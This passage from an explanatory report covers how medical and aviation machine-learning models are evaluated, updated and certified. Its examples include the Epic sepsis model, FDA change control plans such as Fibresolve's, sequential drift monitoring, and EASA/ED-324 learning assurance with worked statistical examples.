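*P* is the situation before the change and *Q* is the situation after it. *R*_P(*x*) is the model's average error on patients with characteristics *x* before the change, and *R*_Q(*x*) is the same average afterwards. Patients of a kind that never appeared before the change have no old error rate. If the new mix includes such patients, we can't apply the old error rates to the whole mix and attribute the rest of the change in error to the changed relation.

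The method avoids the problem with a third, artificial mix *S*, which contains only kinds of patient that are reasonably common both before and after. The total change in error is then the sum of three steps:

1. Keep the old error rates and move from the old mix to the shared one: E_S[*R*_P] − E_P[*R*_P].
2. Keep the shared mix and replace the old error rates with the new ones: E_S[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_P].
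3. Keep the new error rates and move from the shared mix to the new one: E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_Q].

E_S is the average over the shared mix, and E_P and E_Q are the averages over P and Q. The intermediate terms cancel, so the steps always add up to the whole change.

In the following example, all the numbers are invented. An error is either a false alert or a missed case.

| Patients | Share before | Share after | Shared mix | Error rate before | Error rate after |
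|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fever | 70% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Fever | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Severe Covid-19 | 0% | 20% | 0% | unknown | 50% |

The shared mix weights each group in proportion to the smaller of its two shares. The smaller share is 30 percent for each of the first two groups and zero for the third, so the mix is half the first group and half the second.

- Before the change, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent.
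- With the old error rates and the shared mix, it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 percent. Feverish patients were always harder, and having more of them adds 3 points.
- With the new error rates and the shared mix, it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5 percent. The changed meaning of a fever adds 10 points.
- With the new error rates and the new mix, it is 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 31.5 percent. The last 9 points arise because patients with severe Covid-19 take the place of some patients without a fever.

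Of the 22 points, 10 therefore come from the changed relation and 12 from the changed mix. The split depends on how the analyst defines the shared mix. Cai and colleagues prefer to weight each group by *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are its two shares, which gives 2.6, 9.4 and 10.0 points for the three steps in order. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from how the changed mix's points divide between the first and last steps.

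Real patients have too many characteristics for a table like this. Cai and colleagues instead train a second model to predict whether a record comes from before or after the change. Records that it cannot confidently assign to either period represent the kinds of patients seen in both, and the analyst gives them more weight. The analyst also needs some correctly labelled cases from after the change, which take time to collect because doctors can often confirm sepsis only in retrospect.

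Cai and colleagues cite the Epic model as an example of poor performance in use, but they demonstrate their method on other problems, including a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Its accuracy fell from 70 percent in West Virginia, where it was trained, to 61 percent in Maryland. The method would need care if applied to the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, because it splits an average of errors on individual patients, whereas AUROC compares pairs of patients. Also, if Epic and Michigan define sepsis differently, that would appear as a change in the relation between signs and disease, even if the patients were identical.

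### Which part retraining can repair

Reweighting can help with the first 3 points. The developer refits the model on the old records but gives feverish patients more weight, so that the training data resembles the new mix. This requires no new diagnoses. It helps only if the model can become more accurate on those patients, perhaps because the original fit favored the majority at their expense.

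Reweighting the old records cannot recover the 10 points lost to the changed relation, because those records all reflect what a fever meant before the pandemic. The developer needs labelled patients from after the change, or a new input that makes the relation stable again. A Covid-19 test result might do this, if a fever in a patient who tests negative still means roughly what it used to. Without an input that separates the two illnesses, retraining can adjust the level of the scores but may not help the model distinguish the patients.

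The old data contains no patients with severe Covid-19 to reweight. The hospital has to collect examples and retrain the model, but it has few examples in the first weeks of an epidemic. It could switch the alerts off immediately, but it would also lose the correct ones.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and that it can detect sepsis up to four hours before clinicians do. The spokesperson also said the researchers had left out the tuning that should come before real use. The company added that Michigan's low threshold made false alarms more likely.

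It is fair to say that hospitals should tune the model when they install it, but the need for tuning undercuts the idea that it is a finished product. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC takes every possible threshold into account.

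Studies of patient outcomes gave Epic better support. The company cited research on 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4 percent reduction in sepsis deaths. In a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, patients whose care providers could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The trial tested the combined effect of the alerts and the staff's response to them, which an AUROC does not measure. Other hospitals did not necessarily get the same benefit, and Kamran and colleagues mention a 2022 study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

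The model's performance seems to depend a good deal on where it is used. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments in Texas. At a threshold of 6, the model sent alerts in 4.9 percent of them, compared with 18 percent of stays at Michigan. It caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

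### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaces the single formula with many small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. Epic trained it to predict Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ failure. A company spokesperson said in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model. Hospitals can adjust the new model using data from their own past patients. Its inputs still include the medication a patient has received, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

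Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the largest outside test so far in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' first orders | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
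|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The second version lost only a little accuracy when the researchers excluded scores produced after the clinicians' first orders, so it seems to have largely overcome the first version's most damaging weakness. Alerts are still a burden because, over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one case. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients, which left more patients without sepsis to flag by mistake.

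The researchers also ran the first version silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The formula, the definition of sepsis and the testing method were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the patients and how each hospital cares for them. A single national figure would not have predicted how well the model performed at any of the four hospitals.

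Even the new figures leave out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gives no usable warning for them, a threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there.

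The alerts may also have influenced the diagnoses used to judge them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect on diagnoses less likely. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

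Because version 2 is tuned locally, hospitals that use it run different models, and a good result at MetroHealth is only indirect evidence of how well the model works at another hospital. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

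## Planned updates and monitoring for approved medical AI

Epic redesigned its sepsis model four years after releasing it. A company usually needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make such a large change to a model in an authorised medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point and assumes it will stay largely the same, but AI devices usually change while in use.

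A model that never changes may lose accuracy as patients and equipment change, but retraining it may introduce new errors. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan. A company describes the changes it plans to make in its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the plan and the device together. The company can later make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

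### The three parts of a plan

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists each intended change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The company should also state how often it expects to update the model, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether any changes will be automatic.

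In the modification protocol, the company describes how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, which the company sets before it makes the change. The FDA wants each planned change linked to a specific test. These links restore some of the traceability that a learned model lacks.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will limit the risks. If a company plans to retrain its model for a new make of scanner, for example, one risk is that accuracy falls on the old scanners. The assessment should identify the test that would reveal this.

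A company that departs from its plan will probably need a new application before it can release the change. If it releases the change without one, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the new device must match the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated one. This rule guards against gradual decline across products.

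### Fibresolve's permitted changes

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors must distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, some of which need very different treatment. The software reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive", and a team of specialists considers this result alongside other evidence.

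The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* explains why the agency authorised the original version and describes weaknesses in the evidence. The 300 test patients had their scans between 2005 and 2018, so the results might not apply to modern equipment, and specialists had since revised their diagnostic guidelines. The FDA also objected to the study's targets. Sensitivity, the share of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis cases the software detects, only had to match that of five experts who were told to diagnose strictly and found 13 percent of cases. Specificity, the share of other patients it leaves unflagged, had to exceed 80 percent, although the same experts achieved 96 percent. The FDA saw a "small probable benefit" and required a further study on modern scans after release.

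In November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a change control plan for Fibresolve. The plan allows Imvaria to change the model architecture, use new training data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung-function tests. Changing the architecture could replace much of the network, so the plan depends heavily on its acceptance tests. According to the public summary, a new version must perform no worse than the old one, but the summary gives no numerical limits.

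The limits appear in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which Imvaria staff helped to write. The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation in 2024, but the FDA's record shows the later clearance. A new version has to show statistically that

- its sensitivity is above 30 percent,
- its specificity is above 80 percent, and
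- neither figure is 10 or more percentage points below the previous version's.

Version 2 adds age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

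Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. It found three more cases among 83 patients with IPF and produced three fewer false positives among 217 without it, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

The fixed minimums stop a series of updates from each losing a few points and still passing, which the 10-point margin alone might allow. With 83 IPF patients, a version has to find at least 33, or 40 percent, to show at the usual 5 percent significance level that its sensitivity is above 30 percent. Version 1 found 34, one more than the minimum.

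The choice of patients is a more serious problem. Imvaria compared the two versions on the same 300 people whose scans the FDA had called dated. Reusing these patients makes the comparison precise and avoids the cost of a new clinical study, but it cannot show how either version performs on today's scanners. More than half of the patients also had scans with thicker slices than the device's label allows. Among the 137 with permitted scans, version 2's specificity was 84.5 percent, with an interval from 76.0 to 90.4 percent. The study therefore does not establish that specificity is above 80 percent on the scans hospitals are supposed to use.

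### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues counted 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan. The researchers could find a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users for only 72 percent of the plans. They called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

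The rules are still developing. The current edition of the FDA's guidance on these plans, dated August 2025, keeps the same three parts. A new quality-system rule took effect on 2 February 2026, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. It incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, and companies must follow it when making changes under a plan. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for them, according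 to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the law's requirements. A change does not require a new assessment if the company defined it during the first one and included it in the technical documentation.

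*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two uncertainties. The Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, so a company that wrote only "periodic retraining on new data" could not be sure that the exception applied. The Act's idea of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, and a company must therefore assess the same update under two sets of rules that define changes differently. The FDA's plan is the most developed model for supplying the missing detail.

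### A test that can run continuously

A change control plan describes how to update a model, but someone still has to notice when it needs updating. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on "current, practical approaches" to measuring AI devices' performance in real use and detecting when it declines (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*).

Testing each month whether the error rate has risen would produce enough false alarms that staff would soon start to ignore them. If each test uses new patients and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, even when nothing has changed.

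*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a sequential test whose probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the hospital checks. The test is also designed to ignore harmless shifts, because a hospital has little reason to retrain a model that still works well on its new patients.

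Let *R*₀ be the model's true error rate in the original population, and *R* its true average error rate since monitoring began. The hospital chooses a tolerance *ε*, the largest increase it will accept. The test then has three steps:

1. Use the held-out cases to calculate *U*, an upper confidence bound on *R*₀. The probability that *R*₀ is above *U* must be no more than *δ*₁.
2. As correct diagnoses arrive, calculate *L*, a lower confidence bound on *R*. The probability that *L* is ever above *R*, at any point during monitoring, must be no more than *δ*₂.
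3. Raise the alarm when *L* > *U* + *ε*.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose the model is still within tolerance, so *R* ≤ *R*₀ + *ε*. If both bounds are correct, then

*L* ≤ *R* ≤ *R*₀ + *ε* ≤ *U* + *ε*,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm is possible only if at least one bound is wrong, and the probability of that is at most *δ*₁ + *δ*₂. With 2.5 percent for each, the total is 5 percent for the entire life of the monitor.

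The argument holds for any kind of shift. A monitor that tracked only the inputs would miss a change in what a fever indicates, but this test can detect it through the resulting errors. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted pictures to a network that read handwritten digits. The distortions included blurring the picture, drawing a zigzag over the digit, and moving the digit within the picture. Only the last consistently did serious harm to the network's performance, though to a person it is arguably the mildest.

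### An example with late diagnoses

The second step needs a bound that stays valid over repeated checks. A simple way to get one is to give each check a share of *δ*₂. The *k*th check gets *δ*₂ × 6/(π²*k*²), and these shares add up to *δ*₂. After *n* diagnoses, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

*L* = observed error rate − √(ln(1/share)/(2*n*)).

Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that detect problems sooner, but this one is easy to calculate by hand.

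Suppose a lung-scan model was wrong on 10 percent of 1,000 held-out cases. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the upper bound for a sample of this size was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed rate, so *U* would be about 12.5 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound when *L* exceeded about 17.5 percent.

The hospital then replaces its scanner, and the model's error rate rises to 25 percent. It scans 100 patients a month and starts the monitor with the first patient on the new scanner. Each diagnosis takes seven months, close to the median of 213 days among Fibresolve's test patients. For simplicity, assume exactly 25 percent of each month's results are wrong.

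| Months since the new scanner | Diagnoses received | Allowance for chance | Lower bound *L* | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 14.5 points | 10.5% | No |
| 9 | 200 | 11.8 points | 13.2% | No |
| 11 | 400 | 9.3 points | 15.7% | No |
| 14 | 700 | 7.6 points | 17.4% | No |
| 15 | 800 | 7.2 points | 17.8% | Yes |

By the time the alarm sounds, the hospital has scanned 1,500 patients and the model has been wrong about 375 of them, 225 more than it would have been at its original error rate. If diagnoses were immediate, the alarm would have sounded after eight months. Tighter bounds could shorten those eight months, but not the seven-month wait for diagnoses. Even if the error rate had jumped to 40 percent, the alarm would not have sounded until the first diagnoses arrived in month 8.

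Starting the monitor on the day the scanner arrived also made the change easier to detect. Suppose the monitor had already been running for two years at a 10 percent error rate. The average over all patients would then take another two years to reach 17.5 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at regular intervals and raise the alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If the hospital starts a test every month, each with a 5 percent limit, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 months. A 1 percent limit extends this to 100 months, but real problems then take longer to detect.

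### Outcomes that mislead the monitor

The first diagnoses to arrive may be unrepresentative, because doctors can often settle straightforward cases quickly. If the model also finds those cases easier, its early error rate will look too low. The hospital can avoid this by waiting until every patient from a given month has a diagnosis, but this delays the estimate further.

Treatment can also change the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 20 of those 40. The records then show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, although 40 alerts were correct. The more cases of sepsis the alerts help prevent, the less accurate the model appears in these records.

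With Fibresolve, the bias could go the other way. The specialists who make the final diagnosis see the software's output, so if they accept a wrong answer from it, that answer will be recorded as correct. Biopsies provide a more independent check, and 94.7 percent of the test patients had surgical tissue samples. But doctors use Fibresolve before invasive testing, partly in the hope of avoiding some biopsies. If they do avoid them, there will be fewer tissue samples to check the software against. A hospital could ask a second team to diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the output, but that takes specialists' time and doesn't replace the missing tissue.

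An average can also hide a dangerous local failure. Suppose ten scanners each handle 10 patients a month, and one develops a fault that raises the model's error rate on its images from 10 to 50 percent. The overall rate rises only to 14 percent, which is within the tolerance, so the monitor is designed not to raise an alarm. The hospital can catch the fault by running a separate test for each scanner, but it has to decide to do this in advance. If it divides *δ*₂ equally among the tests, the same calculation gives an alarm after five months' worth of diagnoses from the faulty scanner.

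### When the plan does not cover the repair

An alarm does not show what caused the errors, and the plan may not permit the remedy. Fibresolve's plan permits retraining on new data, so Imvaria could add scans from a new type of scanner. However, if Imvaria tested the retrained version on the same 300 patients as before, it could pass without having fixed the problem.

A change in medical practice is harder to handle. If specialists revise the definition of IPF, the diagnoses in the test data become outdated along with the model. The company may then have to change the acceptance test, and the FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to require a new application. An unfamiliar disease that scars the lungs would cause a similar problem, because no patient in the old test set would have it.

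In the meantime, a hospital can stop using the model, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. Stopping requires no change control plan, but the hospital then needs another way to diagnose patients.

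## Aviation's draft rules for certifying learned components

The FDA lets a company retrain an authorised medical model within limits it approved in advance. Aviation authorities are starting more cautiously, requiring engineers to freeze a learned model before it flies and, for now, barring it from an aircraft's most critical functions. Within those limits, regulators and manufacturers are writing rules for learned components that would serve the same purpose as DO-178C does for ordinary flight software.

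### Where the path from requirement to code breaks

The aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assesses whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. The committee later explained to the FAA, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that existing standards depend on a design that people can read, audit and trace back to requirements, which training does not produce.

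The committee's remedy is a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It keeps the existing standards and adds a layer between those for whole systems and those for individual pieces of software and hardware. This layer covers the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. For a runway detector, that might be a neural network and the code that crops the camera image. Engineers write requirements for the constituent as a whole. Below that level, they control the data and the training, then apply DO-178C to the code that runs the finished model.

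The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds, so a qualified model can still make mistakes if they are rare enough. Qualification is a yes-or-no decision, as in ordinary engineering, but it depends on an estimated error rate.

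### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work that gives adequate confidence in a learned component. This work must show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model performs well enough on new and slightly disturbed inputs. EASA developed the approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was building autonomous flight software and so had an interest in workable rules. EASA called their first joint study, published in 2020, a major step towards defining learning assurance.

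The study bent the V-model into a W by adding a second descent and climb for data and training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the steps, illustrated here with a runway detector:

1. Engineers write the system requirements. They might specify daytime approaches to paved runways, from up to three miles away, and a maximum error rate.
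2. They collect and label images to match those requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, they choose the performance measures, the candidate network designs, the rule for selecting a model, and the software and hardware for training.
4. They train candidate models and compare them on the validation set, without touching the test set.
5. They evaluate the selected model on the test set and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
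6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use.
8. They independently verify that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. They verify the requirements for the complete system by conventional methods.

The draft standard sets out a similar process. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes it as two V-shaped phases, the first covering design and validation and the second covering implementation and verification on the target hardware.

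A data set is complete if it has examples from every part of the operational domain, and representative if the examples occur in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose a team describes each approach by distance, angle, sideways offset, light, weather and runway surface, and divides each of these into five bands, giving 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A set with 100 images of each combination would be complete, but if most real approaches fall into a few hundred combinations, its overall error rate could differ greatly from the rate in ordinary flying. A random sample of real approaches would be representative, but would probably leave thousands of combinations empty. The team therefore needs broad data to find weak spots. To estimate how often the detector will fail, it also needs either a representative sample or reliable figures for how common each combination is in real use.

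Both checks can miss a condition that nobody listed, such as sand on the runway.

### Verifying the model that flies

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a less powerful one on the aircraft. For example, a model might detect a runway whenever 0.304*a* − 0.296*b* is above zero, where *a* and *b* are two measurements from the image. If the aircraft's computer stores only two decimal places, both weights become 0.30. When *a* and *b* are both 10, the result falls from 0.08 to 0, and the model no longer detects the runway.

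A good score on the training computer therefore does not automatically apply to the aircraft. Engineers can repeat the accuracy test on the converted model or prove that conversion changes its outputs by less than a safe margin. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that checking the separate software and hardware items is not enough, and that engineers also have to compare the trained model with the implemented one after it is integrated into the system or its software. Under EASA's guidance, a later change to the platform requires an analysis of which earlier evidence still holds.

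### What generalisation bounds demand

Steps and documents cannot establish how often the detector will be wrong on its next thousand approaches, so the Daedalean study drew on the statistical learning theory of generalisation. A generalisation bound limits how far a model's error rate on a data set is likely to be from its error rate on all future inputs from the same distribution. EASA asks applicants to quantify such bounds in its guidance.

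The simplest bound for a finished model uses Hoeffding's inequality. If the model is tested on *n* independent samples, the probability that its observed error rate differs from the true rate by more than *ε* is at most

2e^(−2*nε*²).

To keep this probability below *δ*, the team needs

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²).

For a margin *ε* of 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing 3.69 by 0.000002 gives about 1.84 million samples.

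The zero-failure rule requires far fewer samples. About 3,000 independent samples without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 0.001, also at 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it must hold for any error rate, including rates near 50 percent, where chance has the largest effect. It also limits the difference between the measured and true error rates in both directions, while the zero-failure rule supports only an upper limit on the true rate, and only if the test finds no errors.

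| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|
| True error rate is below 0.001, after no errors | 3,000 |
| True error rate is below 0.001, after one error | 4,700 |
| True error rate is within 0.001 of the observed rate | 1.84 million |
| All 100 models compared on one test set have true rates within 0.001 of their observed rates | 4.15 million |
| A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a true rate within 0.001 of its rate on the training data | 11 trillion |

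The last two rows show how many more examples are needed when a team uses the same data to choose a model and to judge it. If the team picks the best of 100 models on the test set, the bound has to hold for all 100, because any of them might have scored best by luck. Cima and colleagues warn that teams must control such comparisons carefully to keep their guarantees valid. Training chooses among far more networks. A million 32-bit parameters allow 2^32,000,000 different networks, and a simple bound that covers them all needs about 11 trillion examples.

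Researchers have derived tighter bounds by using more information about the network and how it was trained, but these bounds are difficult to turn into certification evidence. EASA managed a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval, in which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet the agency's learning-assurance objectives.

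### A million images may be a thousand approaches

The calculations require independent samples, but images from one approach are not independent. They all show the same runway, and low sun or dirt on the lens can spoil hundreds of consecutive images. A camera that takes ten pictures a second for three minutes per approach would collect 1.84 million images in about 1,025 approaches. If errors within an approach are so closely related that each approach counts as only one sample, the team needs 1.84 million approaches.

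The true requirement usually lies between these figures, and engineers can estimate it by measuring how long errors persist. The FAA and Daedalean did this in a project on a camera-based landing system, described in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). In March 2021, with FAA researchers present, the team tested the system on eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood its failures.

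Eighteen approaches are useful for finding faults and checking that the equipment works in flight, but they are much too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all eighteen had been flawless, they would have supported only the claim that fewer than about 15 percent of such approaches fail.

More data does not help if future flights differ from the sample. Suppose a detector completes 3,000 independent test approaches without an error, but none of them was flown into low sun. An airline then uses it on a route where 2 percent of approaches are flown into low sun, and it fails on half of those. Its error rate is at least 1 percent, ten times the limit that the test appeared to establish. A bound calculated from Hoeffding's inequality with 1.84 million samples would be wrong for the same reason. Cima and colleagues describe checking that the inputs fit the expected distribution as "an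 essential prerequisite" for performance guarantees.

### Searching for a runway detector's failures

When failures are rare, a model handles most randomly chosen test inputs well. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to concentrate tests where failures are likely. One of its examples is a neural network that detects runways.

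The method begins with a few tests and fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results to predict where in the operational domain the detector will fail. It then chooses further tests to explore regions where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain, locate the edges of the predicted failure regions, and sample inside those regions. After each round, it updates the surrogate with the new results.

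The tests now contain far more failures than normal operation would. Importance reweighting corrects for this. If an input has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and the program tests it with probability *q*(*x*), each result receives the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated failure probability is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all *n* tests,

where *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

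This example simplifies the actual study and uses invented numbers. A program runs 10,000 simulated approaches, concentrating on steep ones, where the detector often fails.

| Approach | Share in real use | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 2,000 | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Steep | 8% | 3,000 | 60 | 0.267 | 16 |
| Very steep | 2% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.04 | 80 |
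| All | 100% | 10,000 | 2,062 | | 105 |

The detector failed in 20.6 percent of the tests, but its estimated failure probability in real use is 105/10,000, or 1.05 percent.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the operational profile. If 5 percent of real approaches are very steep and 15 percent are steep, the failure probability is 2.38 percent. If the shares are 0.5 and 4 percent, it is 0.38 percent. The detector and the test results are the same in all three cases. When the engineers learn the correct shares, they can update the estimate in seconds without running another test, which is an advantage over a single held-out score.

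Reweighting cannot help with conditions that nobody tested, such as snow if the simulator has none. The method also gives less precise results for ordinary conditions, because fewer tests cover them. With only two failures in 2,000 normal approaches, the true failure rate for these approaches could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.36 percent, and they make up 90 percent of flying.

Moss and colleagues also use the search to identify the most likely failure. Engineers can investigate that case and perhaps repair it, whatever the overall probability of failure is. But retraining may move the failure regions, so the engineers have to search again afterward.

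### Restricting what a failure can do

Critics can reasonably object that none of these methods comes close to demonstrating the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. Regulators mainly respond by keeping learned components out of functions that must meet this target. The first issue of ED-324 covers only levels C and D, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. EASA will initially apply the same limit. It also does not allow a manufacturer to treat a model as less critical simply because it is part of a larger system.

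The restriction greatly reduces the amount of evidence needed. Level C applies to software whose failure could cause a "major" condition, such as a significant reduction in safety margins. The usual target is at most one such condition per 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. That is still too long for most test programmes, but a fleet of 100 aircraft already in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would complete it in one year.

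The model must also not learn in flight. Both EASA and the FAA are starting with models that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged. The model in service is then the same one that was tested, so the test results continue to apply unless its inputs change. But a frozen model cannot adapt to new runway markings or a different camera, so the manufacturer has to retrain it and produce new evidence.

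Runtime monitors are meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. The landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues tested included a detector for images unlike its training data. Such a monitor may reject an image of a snow-covered runway, but it can miss a rise in the share of very steep approaches or a change in what a runway marking means. EASA (2026) therefore advises authorities to ask manufacturers how they will detect declining performance and data drift after deployment.

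### The dispute over process and product

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to write requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and data completeness, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

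Underspecification supports the FAA's concern, because nobody can tell from process records alone which of several possible models is on the aircraft. But tests of the finished model cover only the inputs that somebody tried, and the records of how the team chose its data may be the only way to discover a missing condition. ED-324 includes verification of the trained model, so the disagreement is largely about how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

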